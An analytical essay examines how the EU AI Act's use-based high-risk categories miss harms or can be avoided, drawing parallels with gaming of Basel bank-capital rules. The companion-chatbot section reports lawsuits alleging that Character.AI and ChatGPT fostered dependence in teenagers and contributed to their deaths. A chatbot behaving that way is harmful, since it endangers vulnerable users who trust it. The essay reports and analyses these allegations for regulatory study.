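Checking whether use categories miss harmful systems means starting with reports of harm. The AI Incident Database collects such reports from the public and experts. According to *How is AI harming us?*, MIT's incident tracker uses a language model to classify about 1,600 of these incidents by cause, type of harm and severity. It also estimates where each would fall under the AI Act. MIT currently places 5% of reported incidents in the banned tier and 26% in the high-risk tier. An older version, *Risk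 Classification Overview*, gave 3% and 35%. In both versions, well over half of the incidents fell into neither tier.

Many of these incidents involve deliberate misuse. In the older version, 329 incidents concerned fraud, scams or targeted manipulation, more than a quarter of the total. According to MIT's *AI Incident Tracker*, systems that generate video, voices or images now account for around half of all reported incidents. Nobody sells a voice generator for the stated purpose of fraud, so a list of intended purposes will not include that use. The Act does require providers to mark synthetic media, and fraud is a crime whatever the tool. But neither rule requires anyone to check how easily a fraudster could use a voice generator before it is sold.

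Judging how well the Act's high-risk tier targets harm requires knowing what share of systems in use belong to it, as well as what share of incidents they produce. If 5% of all systems are high-risk and they produce 26% of the incidents, they cause incidents at nearly seven times the rate of other systems, and the list is a good guide to where harm occurs. If 15% of systems are high-risk, their rate is about twice as high. If 25% are, their rate is almost the same as that of other systems, and the list does little better than a random choice. The incident shares alone therefore don't show that the Act's two strictest tiers miss 69% of the harm.

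| Share of systems that are high-risk | Rate of incidents compared with other systems |
|---|---|
| 5% | 6.7 times |
| 15% | 2.0 times |
| 25% | 1.1 times |

The first two rows use the low and high ends of the Commission's estimate, and the third is close to the institute's share of start-ups. The list could therefore look useful or useless depending on whether one counts applications or firms. The comparison is also rough, because a system with a hundred million users has many more chances to cause an incident than one with a hundred.

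The percentages also treat all incidents alike. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) analyses a similar dataset of 1,498 incidents. Of these, 567 fall under malicious actors and 42 under human-computer interaction, the natural category for unhealthy dependence on a chatbot. A simple count gives a faked celebrity advertisement the same weight as the death of a child. The dataset also rates severity for each of ten types of harm, including physical injury, financial loss and loss of privacy. A fairer test of the list would measure how much of the severe harm came from listed uses.

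Someone must also notice an incident before it can enter the database. TIME reports that journalists cover only some incidents and that people submit only some of those. Coverage is also uneven. *RiskNet* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) grouped news reports into 54,386 incidents and found that about 30% appeared in a single report, while one appeared in 151. These gaps probably make the list look worse than it is, because many of the listed uses are decisions made in private, and their harms are especially likely to be missing. A fake video of a politician is public by nature, but a job applicant rejected by a faulty CV screener may never learn that software was involved. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) treats the harm found in such databases as a lower bound for similar reasons.

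The mix of incidents can change the percentages even if the listed uses become no safer. Suppose a database holds 100 incidents, 35 of them high-risk. If people then report 35 new deepfakes and nothing else, the high-risk share falls from 35% to 26%. That drop happens to match the difference between MIT's two versions, although changes to the classifier may also have contributed. A change in the law can also shift the percentages. If MIT reclassified old incidents under the amended Act, some sexual deepfakes would move into the banned tier.

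The classifier may make many mistakes. MIT reports that its model agrees with human experts about as well as two experts agree with each other, but the pilot check described in its *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) used only ten incidents. Zhang and colleagues tested several other models on a much larger, expert-labelled set. The models chose the same AI Act tier as the experts only 50% to 54% of the time, compared with 91% to 94% for whether the incident happened before or after the system's release. The release question is much easier because nearly all incidents happen after release. Even so, tier labels that are wrong almost half the time could greatly change the overall shares. The Act classifies systems by their intended purpose, which news reports rarely state.

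The tracker is therefore good evidence that many reported harms come from systems outside the listed uses, especially generators of synthetic media. It cannot show what share of all harm the list misses. Individual cases are more useful for understanding why the list leaves out a particular harm.

### Companion chatbots

None of the eight areas in Annex III covers companion chatbots, and the Commission cannot add a ninth. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which made the companion app Character.AI, alleging that the app had caused the death of her 14-year-old son. According to *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026), a summary of court records published by an app company, a federal judge in Florida allowed most of the claims to proceed in May 2025. The judge held that the app was a product for the purposes of claims about defects in its design, such as the alleged lack of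 age checks and reporting tools, but not claims about the ideas expressed in it.

The parties settled, and Garcia withdrew the case in October 2026. Three other families also settled with the company. It filed for bankruptcy the same month, after several lawsuits over the deaths of minors. *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Dupré, 2026) reports that the company had also had serious revenue problems. By late October no court had found a chatbot company liable for a death or an injury.

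Parents in these cases have alleged the gravest kind of harm from a use that EU legislators left off their list of high-risk uses. A settlement does not establish that a chatbot caused a death, and because these events took place in the United States, they cannot show that the EU's law failed. The Act's transparency duty would not have helped much, because a teenager can know that a companion is a machine and still become dependent on it. To use the ban on harmful manipulation, someone would have to prove both the manipulation and the harm. If companions were classed as high-risk, the provider would have to look for foreseeable risks and reduce them before selling the app. That assessment ought to find faults such as missing age checks.

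Adding companions to the list might not be enough, because more recent lawsuits concern a different kind of product. On 14 October 2026 eight American state attorneys general sued OpenAI over ChatGPT, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). The same week Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents families and other plaintiffs, announced three more suits against the company, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. OpenAI responded that no system is perfect and pointed to its protections for teenagers (Stanciuc, 2026, *‘OpenAI is hurting kids’*). No court has ruled on these claims.

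ChatGPT is a general assistant, though people can use it for company. If the EU listed companions as a use, OpenAI might be able to keep ChatGPT out of the category by consistently excluding companionship from its stated purposes, even though a lonely teenager could still talk to it every night. ChatGPT and Character.AI can both hold long, personal conversations with a child who may trust them. A rule based on that ability would cover both, but it would also cover most other chatbots, including many that never do anyone serious harm. It would need a further test, perhaps of who uses the system or what protections it has.

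### Sexualised deepfakes

The EU did adopt a test of this sort for sexualised deepfakes. The Act's original duties to mark synthetic images and disclose deepfakes help viewers who might be deceived, but they do little for a woman whose colleagues are passing around a fake nude picture of her, because labelling the picture as artificial does not stop it from circulating.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the July amendment to the Act, went further by banning systems that generate such pictures or child sexual abuse material. Under Article 5(1a), the ban can apply to a provider because of either a system's intended purpose or its capabilities and safeguards.

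If a company sells an app for undressing people in photographs, the app's purpose is enough to justify scrutiny, and officials don't need to ask how it works.

If the company sells a general image editor instead, officials have to examine the product. They first ask whether its design, training, capabilities or features make such images a foreseeable result that users can reproduce without significantly modifying the system. If so, they ask whether the provider has adequate safeguards that reliably prevent such images, even under foreseeable misuse, and correct any misuse that is observed or reported. The law can therefore treat two equally capable editors differently because one provider has taken better precautions.

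A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system for the purpose of making such material. An advertising agency that uses a poorly protected image editor to retouch pictures of shoes does not break it, although the editor's provider may.

Under this test, a provider cannot escape the ban by advertising the editor for holiday photographs, as it could under a rule based only on intended purpose. But the test is less predictable than a list, because a provider may not know whether its safeguards are "reasonable and adequate" until a regulator or a court has considered similar ones. The requirement about modification also makes the ban's boundary uncertain. If a developer publishes a general image model and a stranger retrains it on pornography, the developer may be outside the ban, while the stranger would be covered once they distributed the new version for that purpose.

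The test also covers only harms that legislators have already named. MIT found that incidents involving image, video and voice generators had risen dramatically since 2022, so the ban came about four years after the increase began. Because Article 5(1a) applies only to sexual material, it still does not cover a voice generator that lets a fraudster imitate someone's daughter and ask for money, even though that misuse may be just as foreseeable and the safeguards just as poor.

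## How can a provider stay out of a use category?

A provider can avoid much of the EU AI Act's high-risk list by describing its product differently, because the provider writes the intended purpose. It cannot avoid the ban on sexualised deepfakes this way. The Act also exempts listed systems that play only a minor part in a decision, and it excludes many convenience features in products such as lifts and boilers. A provider can use any of these routes without gaming the rules.

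### Writing the intended purpose

In its draft guidelines on Annex III, the European Commission calls the intended purpose "the only relevant determinant" of whether a system falls within a listed use. The provider judges this before selling the system, and national authorities can check the judgement afterwards. Makers of some health products can similarly limit what they claim.

Suppose the vendor of the CV screener rewrites its brochure to call the product a "document organiser" that "brings the most relevant files to the top". Existing customers know what it is for, and new ones can guess. The software and the risk to applicants are unchanged, so the vendor is gaming the rules. This may not work, because sales statements count too, and a salesperson who mentions job applicants would reveal the product's real use, though somebody would have to hear the pitch and report it.

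Other providers are outside the list without having changed anything. The entry on credit scoring covers natural persons, meaning human beings and not companies. In one of the European Commission's examples, software that assesses only companies is not high-risk, even if it assesses an owner who is personally backing the company's loan and could lose their house. In another example, an accounting firm uses AI to detect money laundering. Law enforcement is a listed area, but the firm is meeting its own legal duty and not acting for the police, so its system is not high-risk either, although a wrong flag could still harm a client.

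These are cases of lawful non-coverage. If they leave serious risks unexamined, the category has misfired and someone has to redraw it.

When a provider describes a system's purpose vaguely, it is hard to tell whether the system lawfully falls outside the category or the provider is gaming the rules. Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, recommends that providers report the intended purpose more precisely and in a form that others can test. Ferrario also argues that the Act has no auditable criterion for deciding whether two systems on sale at the same time are the same system. This would matter if the vendor sold its screener in two editions, a "recruitment edition" that met all the high-risk duties and a cheaper "office edition" with a different manual. Even if officials established that the code was identical, they would still have to argue about the purpose.

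### Does paragraph 12 cover every general assistant?

Paragraph 12 of the European Commission's draft guidelines covers systems with vague purposes. A system presented as suitable for almost anything counts as high-risk unless its provider consistently excludes high-risk uses. The Commission adds that this applies particularly where such uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable, given what the system can do. The test is formally about purpose, but it also depends on capability. For example, an assistant that cannot read documents is unlikely to be used to screen CVs, even if its provider has not excluded that use.

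Under paragraph 12, a provider can no longer stay off the list by saying nothing about what its product is for. It can still stay off by stating that the product is not intended for a listed use, such as ranking CVs, and the paragraph does not require the product to refuse a request to do so.

Suppose a large company and a small firm sell equally capable assistants. The large company excludes every Annex III use in its manual, terms and website, and stops advertising to personnel departments. The small firm, which has no lawyer, sells its assistant as "help with any task". The small firm's assistant is high-risk and the large company's is not, though both will rank applicants if an employer asks. The large company does lose customers who want a recruitment tool. That loss would ruin a specialist vendor but would hardly affect a seller of general assistants.

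Paragraph 12 therefore covers only general assistants with careless paperwork, which are not necessarily the dangerous ones. But business groups fear the draft could pull too many systems into the high-risk class, including general-purpose AI, according to Borak (2026), in *Draft EU guidelines could classify more AI systems as high-risk, industry warns*. This worry is reasonable for firms that have never thought about Annex III, but weaker for firms that can afford to rewrite their documents.

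The legal basis of the paragraph is also uncertain. The Act defines intended purpose by what the provider has specified. A court might decide that a provider that never mentioned recruitment had not specified it, or equally that "any task" includes recruitment. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

The Commission missed its original deadline of 2 February 2026 for the guidelines, as Hogan Lovells notes in *European Commission publishes long-awaited guidelines on high-risk AI systems*. It published the draft in May, closed the consultation on 23 July and plans to adopt the final version by the end of the year, according to Secure Privacy, a company that sells compliance software. Uuk (2026) did not list the adoption among the developments in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* on 24 November.

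### Declaring a listed system not high-risk

A provider whose system falls within a listed use can still declare it not high-risk under Article 6(3) of the Act. The system must meet at least one of four conditions, which the European Commission illustrates in its draft guidelines.

| Condition in Article 6(3) | Could qualify | Would not qualify |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by the grade applied for | Marking documents as "useful" or "less useful" |
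| (b) Improving the result of finished human work | Flagging contradictions in a finished report | Proposing a substantially different conclusion |
| (c) Detecting patterns in past decisions, or departures from them | Comparing completed benefit checks with earlier ones, for quality control | Proposing outcomes for live cases |
| (d) Preparing for an assessment | Giving an official the relevant legal provisions | Recommending a decision in a particular case |

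The idea behind all the conditions is that such systems do not materially influence the decision. Condition (c) allows the most influence, because the system's findings can lead someone to reverse a finished assessment. But a person must first carry out a proper review, and the system must supply enough information about the discrepancy for them to do so.

The Commission wants these conditions read narrowly, and Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) warns that the exemption may be narrower than many providers expect. Having a person approve the output is not enough to qualify. The rule on combined systems also stops a provider from splitting a CV screener into several small programs and claiming the exemption for each.

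The exemption is also unavailable to any system that profiles people. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their ability, reliability or likely behaviour. The CV screener does this, so it stays high-risk even if its vendor gives it only a minor role. The same would apply to a general assistant that paragraph 12 had brought in because it could rank applicants.

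The profiling exception can have odd results. The European Commission describes a system that looks for inconsistencies in a company's hiring decisions, which might qualify under condition (c). If the system also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics, it is profiling them and loses the exemption. An employer that uses a system to check an interviewer for prejudice could therefore face the full set of duties, while one that uses a system to file applicants' documents would not.

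A system can meet a condition for exemption and still do harm. The Commission suggests that software that spots incomplete forms and starts returning them to applicants could count as performing a narrow procedural task. If a benefits office's program wrongly returned 2% of complete forms, those families would get their money late even though nobody had judged their cases. The Commission accepts that some risks may remain in exempt systems, and says there is no separate assessment of whether an exempt system is dangerous. An authority could argue that wrongly returning a form materially influences the outcome, but the provider could cite the Commission's own example in its defense.

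A provider that uses the exemption must document its reasoning before sale and show it to the authorities on request, under Article 6(4) of the Act. Article 49(2) also requires it to register itself and the system in an EU database. In 2025 the Commission proposed abolishing the registration duty, but the European Union's July amendment left both articles unchanged. The duties do not apply yet, so nobody can count the providers that rely on the exemption.

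A provider that words its system's purpose to fall outside Annex III has neither of these duties, because by its own account it has nothing to be exempt from. The vendor of the "document organiser" would not appear in any register, while a more candid competitor with a harmless filing program for personnel departments would have to register it. Officials who search the database for misclassified systems will therefore find providers that acknowledged being close to an Annex III use, but not the vendor.

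Article 80 of the Act lets authorities re-examine a system that they think a provider has wrongly declared exempt. They can order the provider to comply, and can fine it if it misclassified the system to get around the rules rather than by mistake, though proving intent may take some time.

### Convenience features and safety components

The use category of AI built into a product often depends on whether the AI is a safety component. The European Union's July amendment excludes convenience and efficiency features unless their failure would endanger health and safety. Under the amendment, a component has a safety function only if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property.

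Without the failure test, manufacturers would have had much the same freedom that Annex III gives software vendors. A lift maker, for example, could have stayed out of the category by calling the program that closes the doors an efficiency feature.

The European Commission's draft guidelines on products use two heating programs to show what counts as a safety component. A manufacturer might advertise both as saving energy. One adjusts how a household appliance burns gas. It is a safety component if its failure could release carbon monoxide or cause a fire or an explosion. The other learns when the family is at home and schedules the heating to match. It isn't a safety component, because its failure would only leave the family cold or with a larger bill.

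The Commission rates the provider's control over classification as "High" under the test of purpose, which relies mainly on the instructions and advertising. It rates that control as "Lower" under the test of failure, which relies mainly on the system's design and the ways it can go wrong. A manufacturer can rewrite a brochure in an afternoon, but would have to redesign the appliance to stop a faulty program from producing carbon monoxide. The redesign would make people safer, so a rule of this kind should encourage it.

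The boundary is still open to argument. In May the Commission wrote of failures that "could" endanger people, but the July amendment uses "would". Under the draft, most smart thermostats fall outside the category, but some might fall inside it, depending on their design and on whether children or vulnerable people are likely to use them. A manufacturer would prefer the July wording and argue that a bedroom left cold by a failed thermostat could harm a frail customer but normally would not.

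This route into the category covers only products that need an independent assessor. Some product laws let a manufacturer assess its own product if it follows official standards, but the European Commission explains that choosing this option does not change the product's classification. The July amendment does remove products from the category if they need an independent assessor solely for reasons unrelated to health and safety, such as radio interference.

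### Risk hacking

Providers can also influence how much scrutiny they get by choosing how to measure risk, which Gasiola and colleagues call "risk hacking". They have some latitude in dealing with uncertainty as well.

Suppose the vendor of the CV screener tests it on 300 applications and finds no unfair rejections. A vendor that used only the observed rate would estimate the probability of an unfair rejection as zero. A Bayesian statistician who started by assuming every possible rate was equally likely, then updated on the test results, would estimate about 0.33%. A cautious statistician might report the upper end of a 95% confidence range, about 1%. If employers use the screener on a million applications a year, these figures imply zero, about 3,300 or about 10,000 unfair rejections. All three come from the same 300 tests, with no falsified data.

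A larger test would narrow the range. If the vendor found no unfair rejections in 30,000 applications, the cautious estimate would fall to about 0.01%, or 100 cases a year. But a vendor that reports zero after 300 tests has no reason to pay for another 29,700, especially since they might reveal unfair rejections.

The effect on classification depends on how one reads Article 6(3). Gasiola and colleagues read it as allowing a provider to remove a listed system from the high-risk class after finding that harm is improbable. On the Commission's draft reading, only the four conditions count, so a provider that estimated the probability of harm at zero would still have to show that its system performs a minor task. Statistics would then help providers little at this stage, and a careful description of the task would help them more.

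Other parts of the Act also depend on estimates of risk. A provider of a high-risk system must assess its risks and reduce them to an acceptable level, and the ban on exploiting people's vulnerabilities depends partly on whether significant harm is reasonably likely. Gasiola and colleagues suggest requiring estimates under several interpretations of probability, so an official could see all three of the screener's figures instead of only the most favorable one. They acknowledge that measurement can be expensive, particularly for small companies. Their argument is about incentives, and they do not document a company that has acted on them.

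### New York City's law on hiring tools

Better evidence on how companies behave comes from New York City, which has enforced a law on hiring software since July 2023. The law, Local Law 144, requires employers that use an "automated employment decision tool" to have an independent auditor test it for bias every year, to publish a summary of the results and to notify candidates.

The law covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion, and the city's rules define this phrase narrowly. A tool is covered only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached in another way. The law applies, for example, if an employer gives the software's score 40% of the weight and an interview and a written test 30% each. It doesn't apply if the score counts for 30% and the others for 35% each, although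 the score may still determine who gets the job. Employers judge for themselves whether the law applies and don't have to disclose their conclusion to anyone.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices to candidates from 13. The title refers to the difficulty of interpreting missing reports. Employers have so much discretion over whether the law covers them that a missing report does not show that an employer has broken it.

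The other 373 employers may have had different reasons for posting no audit. Some may have used no such software. Some may have used it but given its score less weight than an interview, in which case the law did not cover them. An employer would be evading the law if it lowered the score's official weight to escape coverage while its recruiters kept following the ranking. Others may have been covered and ignored their duties, which is easy where enforcement is weak. A job applicant looking at an employer's website could not tell which reason applied.

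The remedies differ too. A wider definition would cover the employers that are lawfully outside the current one, but it would do nothing about those already ignoring the law. Those employers might respond to inspections and fines, though the fines start low, at $500 for a first violation. To catch evasion, inspectors would need records of how recruiters actually used the scores.

The audits that Wright and colleagues found may be unrepresentative. Auditors calculate an impact ratio, which divides the rate at which a tool selects one group by the rate for the group it selects most often. If it selects 30% of men and 21% of women, the ratio for women is 0.7. American employment lawyers often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning of discrimination, and nearly all the published ratios were above that level. The tools may have been fair, or employers with worse results may have concluded that the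 law did not apply to them.

A December 2025 audit of the city's enforcement by the New York State Comptroller helps to separate these explanations. The responsible city department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The state's auditors reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential cases. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two. That is not surprising, since candidates may not know that software scored them. When the auditors made test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline, three-quarters were misrouted.

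Weak enforcement therefore explains part of New York's low figures, but neither study can show how large a part, or how many employers deliberately arranged to fall outside the definition. In the earlier example, the share of harmful systems that providers relabelled, one half, was only an illustration, and the New York studies don't provide a real figure to replace it.

The EU's registration duty would remove some of this uncertainty, because a provider claiming the Article 6(3) exemption must put its claim on record. New York requires nothing similar of employers that decide they are not covered. But the EU also relies on companies to classify themselves, and not only under its use categories. Uuk reports that several civil society groups complain in an open letter that the Act's most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify what developers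 say about their models, including how much computation they used.

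## What happened when bank capital was set by asset category?

The EU's list of high-risk AI uses has not yet taken effect, but bank regulators have run a comparable scheme since 1988. They sorted loans by type, gave each type a fixed weight, and required banks with more heavily weighted loans to rely less on borrowed money. Banks learned to exploit the categories. Regulators later let the largest banks measure the risk of each loan themselves, but those measurements had problems too.

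### What bank capital does

Suppose a bank has lent out 100 million. It borrowed 92 million of this from depositors, and its shareholders supplied the other 8 million, which is the bank's capital. If borrowers fail to repay 5 million, the shareholders lose 5 million and the bank can still pay back its depositors. If borrowers fail to repay 10 million, the bank has 90 million left but owes 92 million. Capital is the part of the bank's funding that it doesn't have to pay back, and the bank lends it out along with the deposits rather than keeping it in a vault.

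Shareholders usually want a bank to hold less capital than the public would like. A profit of 1 million is a return of 12.5% on capital of 8 million, but 25% on capital of 4 million. Governments also insure deposits and tend to rescue large banks, so other people bear part of the cost when a bank takes too many risks. A capital requirement makes the owners bear more of that cost.

### The 1988 Accord

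The first international standard was the Basle Committee on Banking Supervision's *International Convergence of Capital Measurement and Capital Standards* (1988), which people now call Basel I. Supervisors from twelve rich countries agreed it, and about 100 countries had adopted it a decade later. The calculation is short:

Required capital = 8% × risk weight × amount lent

At least half of the capital had to be shareholders' money and published reserves, and the rest could include weaker forms such as some long-term debt. Each asset's weight depended on the type of borrower or loan.

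| Weight | Examples | Capital for a loan of 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | Governments in the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries | 0 |
| 20% | Banks in OECD countries | 1.6 million |
| 50% | Mortgages on homes that people live in or rent | 4 million |
| 100% | Companies; governments outside the OECD that borrow in foreign currency | 8 million |

The Committee admitted that the weights involved "some broad-brush judgements". It gave home loans a lower weight because they had caused very few losses in most countries, and it kept loans to speculative property developers out of that category.

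The reasons for the OECD line had less to do with risk. The Committee had considered a simple split between domestic and foreign borrowers. Banks objected that this ignored real differences between foreign countries. The Committee gave more weight to the members of the European Community, who insisted on treating one another's governments and banks alike. OECD membership therefore became a proxy for creditworthiness. When South Korea joined the OECD in December 1996, the capital that the Accord required for a $100 million loan to its government fell from $8 million to zero. Less than a year later, the country asked the International Monetary Fund for a rescue.

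The Accord also sorted credit lines by length. If a bank promised a company a credit line of 100 million for more than a year, half of it counted as a loan, so the bank needed 4 million of capital. If the promise lasted a year or less, the bank needed none. The Committee described the longer term as "serving broadly as a proxy for higher risk facilities". Credit lines of 364 days became a standard product, and a bank could renew one every year for a customer who wanted credit for five years.

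### The same charge for safe and shaky companies

The 100% category included both companies that had never missed a payment and companies that were close to bankruptcy. Suppose a loan to a safe company earns the bank 0.8 million a year after average losses, and a loan of the same size to a risky company earns 1.6 million because the risky company pays more interest. The bank needs 8 million of capital for either loan, so it earns 10% on that capital by lending to the safe company and 20% by lending to the risky one.

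A careful banker might want 3 million of capital behind the safe loan and 12 million behind the risky one. The Accord required more than that for the safe loan and less for the risky one, which gave the bank an incentive to choose the risky loan.

*Capital Requirements and Bank Behaviour* (Jackson, Furfine and colleagues, 1999), a review of more than 130 papers for the Basel Committee, calls this practice cherry-picking. In its example, a bank makes fewer loans rated BBB and more with the weaker BB rating. The bank's official capital ratio stays the same while its risk increases.

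The incentive is clear, but the review found no reliable evidence on whether banks became riskier overall. One paper it covers estimated that the riskiness of 98 American banks' assets doubled after the United States introduced an earlier capital rule in 1981. But riskiness rose just as much at banks that already had plenty of capital, even though the rule should hardly have affected them. Banks did not publish how risky their loans were within each category, so researchers had to infer it from share prices.

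The Accord probably also did some good. The average capital ratio of large banks in the main industrial countries rose from 9.3% in 1988 to 11.2% in 1996, and the countries that started near or below 8% improved most. Jackson and colleagues could not separate the effect of the rule from the effect of pressure from investors, although a common ratio may have helped investors spot weak banks.

### Selling loans and keeping the losses

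Securitisation gave banks a cheaper way to exploit the categories. A bank sells a pool of loans to a company set up only to hold them, which pays for them by selling securities to investors. If the investors take on the risk of the loans, the bank no longer needs to hold capital against them. But to reassure investors, banks often promised to cover the first part of any losses.

Suppose a bank securitises 100 million of good company loans and promises to cover the first 3 million of losses. Under the American version of the rules that Jackson and colleagues describe, the bank had to hold capital equal to its promise, so its requirement fell from 8 million to 3 million. If 2 million of the loans go bad in a recession, the bank bears the whole loss, as it would have before the sale.

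The rule was reasonable in one respect, because the bank could not lose more than 3 million on the pool and had 3 million of capital to cover that loss. But small losses are much more likely than large ones, so the bank still bore nearly all the losses it could expect in most years. It could also use the 5 million of capital it had freed to support another 62.5 million of company loans. If a bank did this often enough, its capital ratio looked high compared with the risks it still had.

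By March 1998 the ten largest American banking groups had about $200 billion of securitised loans outstanding, not counting mortgages. On average, this was more than a quarter of their risk-weighted loans. Banks would have securitised some of these loans under any rules, because securitisation is also a useful way to raise money. Jackson and colleagues still concluded that the practice was making the capital ratio less meaningful for certain banks.

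### Conduits and their guarantees

Banks took this method much further in the next decade. *Securitization without risk transfer* (Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez, 2013) studied conduits, companies that banks and other sponsors set up to hold assets such as mortgages and securities made from them. A conduit typically bought assets that would take three to five years to pay off. It paid for them by borrowing from investors for 30 days or less, and borrowed again when that debt fell due. This debt, called commercial paper, grew from $650 billion in January 2004 to $1.3 trillion in July 2007.

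The investors were mainly money market funds, which wanted something as safe as cash. Almost every sponsor therefore guaranteed that investors would be repaid, and American capital rules treated the guarantees very differently.

| Guarantee | When the sponsor had to repay investors | Capital under US rules before 2004 | Share of paper, January 2007 | Share in default by December 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
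| Credit | Whatever had happened to the assets | Same as for assets on the bank's own books | 13% | 0% |
| Liquidity | Unless the assets were already in default | None | 61% | 0% |
| Extendible notes | As for liquidity, but the conduit could first delay repayment, usually by up to 60 days | None | 19% | 7.4% |
| Structured investment vehicle | As for liquidity, but the conduit also had longer-term debt without a guarantee | None | 7% | 16.6% |

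Regulators required no capital for a liquidity guarantee because it was supposed to cover only a shortage of cash. If the assets went bad, investors were meant to take the loss. But the banks wrote the definition of default, and they usually tied it to something that changes slowly, such as the share of borrowers who had fallen behind. Half of the outstanding paper matured within 28 days, so investors could see trouble coming and collect their money before the assets officially defaulted. The liquidity guarantee therefore worked almost exactly like a credit guarantee, which did require capital.

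Like the vendor that renamed its CV screener a "document organiser", the banks had chosen the words that determined their legal category.

American regulators had a chance to stop the growth of conduits. After the energy company Enron, which had hidden debts in similar vehicles, collapsed in 2001, the body that writes American accounting rules moved to put conduits back on banks' balance sheets, and their growth stalled. But in July 2004 the banking regulators let banks permanently leave these assets out of their risk-weighted total, and set the capital requirement for a liquidity guarantee at a tenth of the full amount. A bank that guaranteed $100 million of assets with a risk weight of 100% needed $0.8 million of capital instead of $8 million. Between September 2004 and July 2007, commercial banks' paper with liquidity guarantees rose from $500 billion to $900 billion.

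The timing alone proves little, because nearly all lending grew in those years. Spain and Portugal offer a better test. Their regulators required the same capital for a conduit's assets as for a bank's own, and their banks sponsored no conduits. Acharya and colleagues also found that banks with less equity relative to their size used liquidity guarantees more, but not credit guarantees, which gave investors the same protection without saving the bank any capital.

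Banks would have had little reason to run conduits without the capital saving. By a rough calculation in the same study, a bank earned about 0.1% a year on a conduit's assets, but holding full capital against them, as it had to for its own assets, would have cost about 0.4%. On 100 million of assets, it would have lost 300,000 a year instead of earning 100,000.

In August 2007 the French bank BNP Paribas stopped withdrawals from three funds because it could no longer value their American mortgage securities. Investors refused to renew their loans to conduits, and by December the paper outstanding had fallen to $833 billion. The banks' guarantees worked as designed. Only 2.5% of the paper outstanding in July 2007 had defaulted by the end of 2008, and investors with a liquidity guarantee got all their money back.

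Sponsors bore almost all the losses. Nobody published how much the assets lost, so Acharya and colleagues assumed rates of 5% and 15%. These rates imply losses of $68 billion to $204 billion for sponsors, compared with about $2 billion to $5 billion for investors. Some banks had little capital to absorb such losses. At the start of 2007, Citigroup's conduits had issued $93 billion of paper, slightly more than its entire core capital, and the Dutch bank ABN Amro's conduits had issued more than twice its core capital.

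### Government debt with a weight of zero

The categories could also fail when banks followed them honestly. Greece belonged to the OECD and the euro area, so banks needed no capital for Greek government bonds. Lenders began to doubt in 2009 that Greece could repay its debts, and in 2012 private bondholders had to accept a cut of more than half in the face value of their bonds. A bank that still held 100 million euros of the bonds lost over 50 million, and the rules had not required it to hold any capital against that loss.

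The rule misfired without any gaming, since banks did not have to relabel Greek bonds to get the zero weight. Acharya and colleagues note that the banks' main capital ratios did not reflect the danger either, because bonds with a zero weight add nothing to risk-weighted assets. A bank could double its holdings without changing its ratio.

Only a change in the risk weight could have corrected this, and that is politically difficult when the governments that approve the rules are also the borrowers. Euro-area banks can still apply a zero risk weight to euro-area governments' debt in euros.

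### When banks measured the risk themselves

Regulators' main response to the crude categories was Basel II, which Germany and other countries introduced in 2007. A bank could follow fixed standard rules or, if its supervisor approved, use its own statistical models to estimate the probability that each borrower would default within a year. The capital requirement rises with this probability, so a bank should need much less capital for a loan to a safe company than for the same loan to a risky one.

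The models were expensive, so only the largest banks adopted them. Many of these banks ended up with more than 100 models and thousands of parameters, all of which supervisors were supposed to check.

Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021) were able to test the results unusually well in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* because German supervisors approved banks' models one portfolio at a time. For several years, large banks had some loans under their own models and others still under the standard approach. They estimated default probabilities for both, but the estimates affected required capital only for the loans under the models.

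Suppose a machine-tool maker borrows from two large banks. One bank has moved its loan to the new approach, and the other is waiting for approval. Both estimate the chance that the company will default in the next year. If their estimates differ systematically according to which bank can save capital, the company cannot be the reason for the difference.

For the same company in the same year, banks reported a probability of default 22% to 29% lower when the estimate affected their capital requirements. The median estimate of 0.38%, for example, would fall to about 0.27% to 0.30%. Behn and colleagues calculate that the lower estimates reduced capital requirements by 12.5% to 17.5%.

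Actual defaults showed that the lower estimates were the wrong ones. If the banks had used real default rates instead of their own estimates, they would have needed €34.7 billion (76%) more capital for the loans under the models. The banks also charged higher interest on these loans, which suggests that they knew the risk. The pattern held every year until the data ended in 2012, through a recession and a recovery, so a single bad year cannot explain it.

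The study found no falsified numbers. When an existing loan moved from the standard approach to a model, its estimated risk did not change significantly. The gap was largest for loans made in the year after the reform, and it was wider at banks short of capital. Behn and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a statistic tends to stop being reliable once people use it as a target. A loan officer may leave out a bad impression of a company's management when no rule requires it to go into the model, and this would leave no altered records for a supervisor to find.

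The reform achieved part of its purpose, because the large banks directed more of their new lending to companies their models rated as safe. But the models underestimated defaults most for these companies. The large banks also increased their lending by about 9% compared with banks that stayed with the standard approach, so the banks whose failure would do the most damage gained market share. Behn and colleagues did not assess whether the extra lending was worth the extra risk.

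This result is a serious concern for proposals to replace use categories with measured properties in AI law. German supervisors had years of data on which loans had defaulted, and they approved every model in advance, but the estimates were still too low where a low estimate saved money.

### The leverage ratio and the output floor

After the financial crisis, the Basel Committee added two cruder rules in Basel III to limit the damage when weights or models are wrong.

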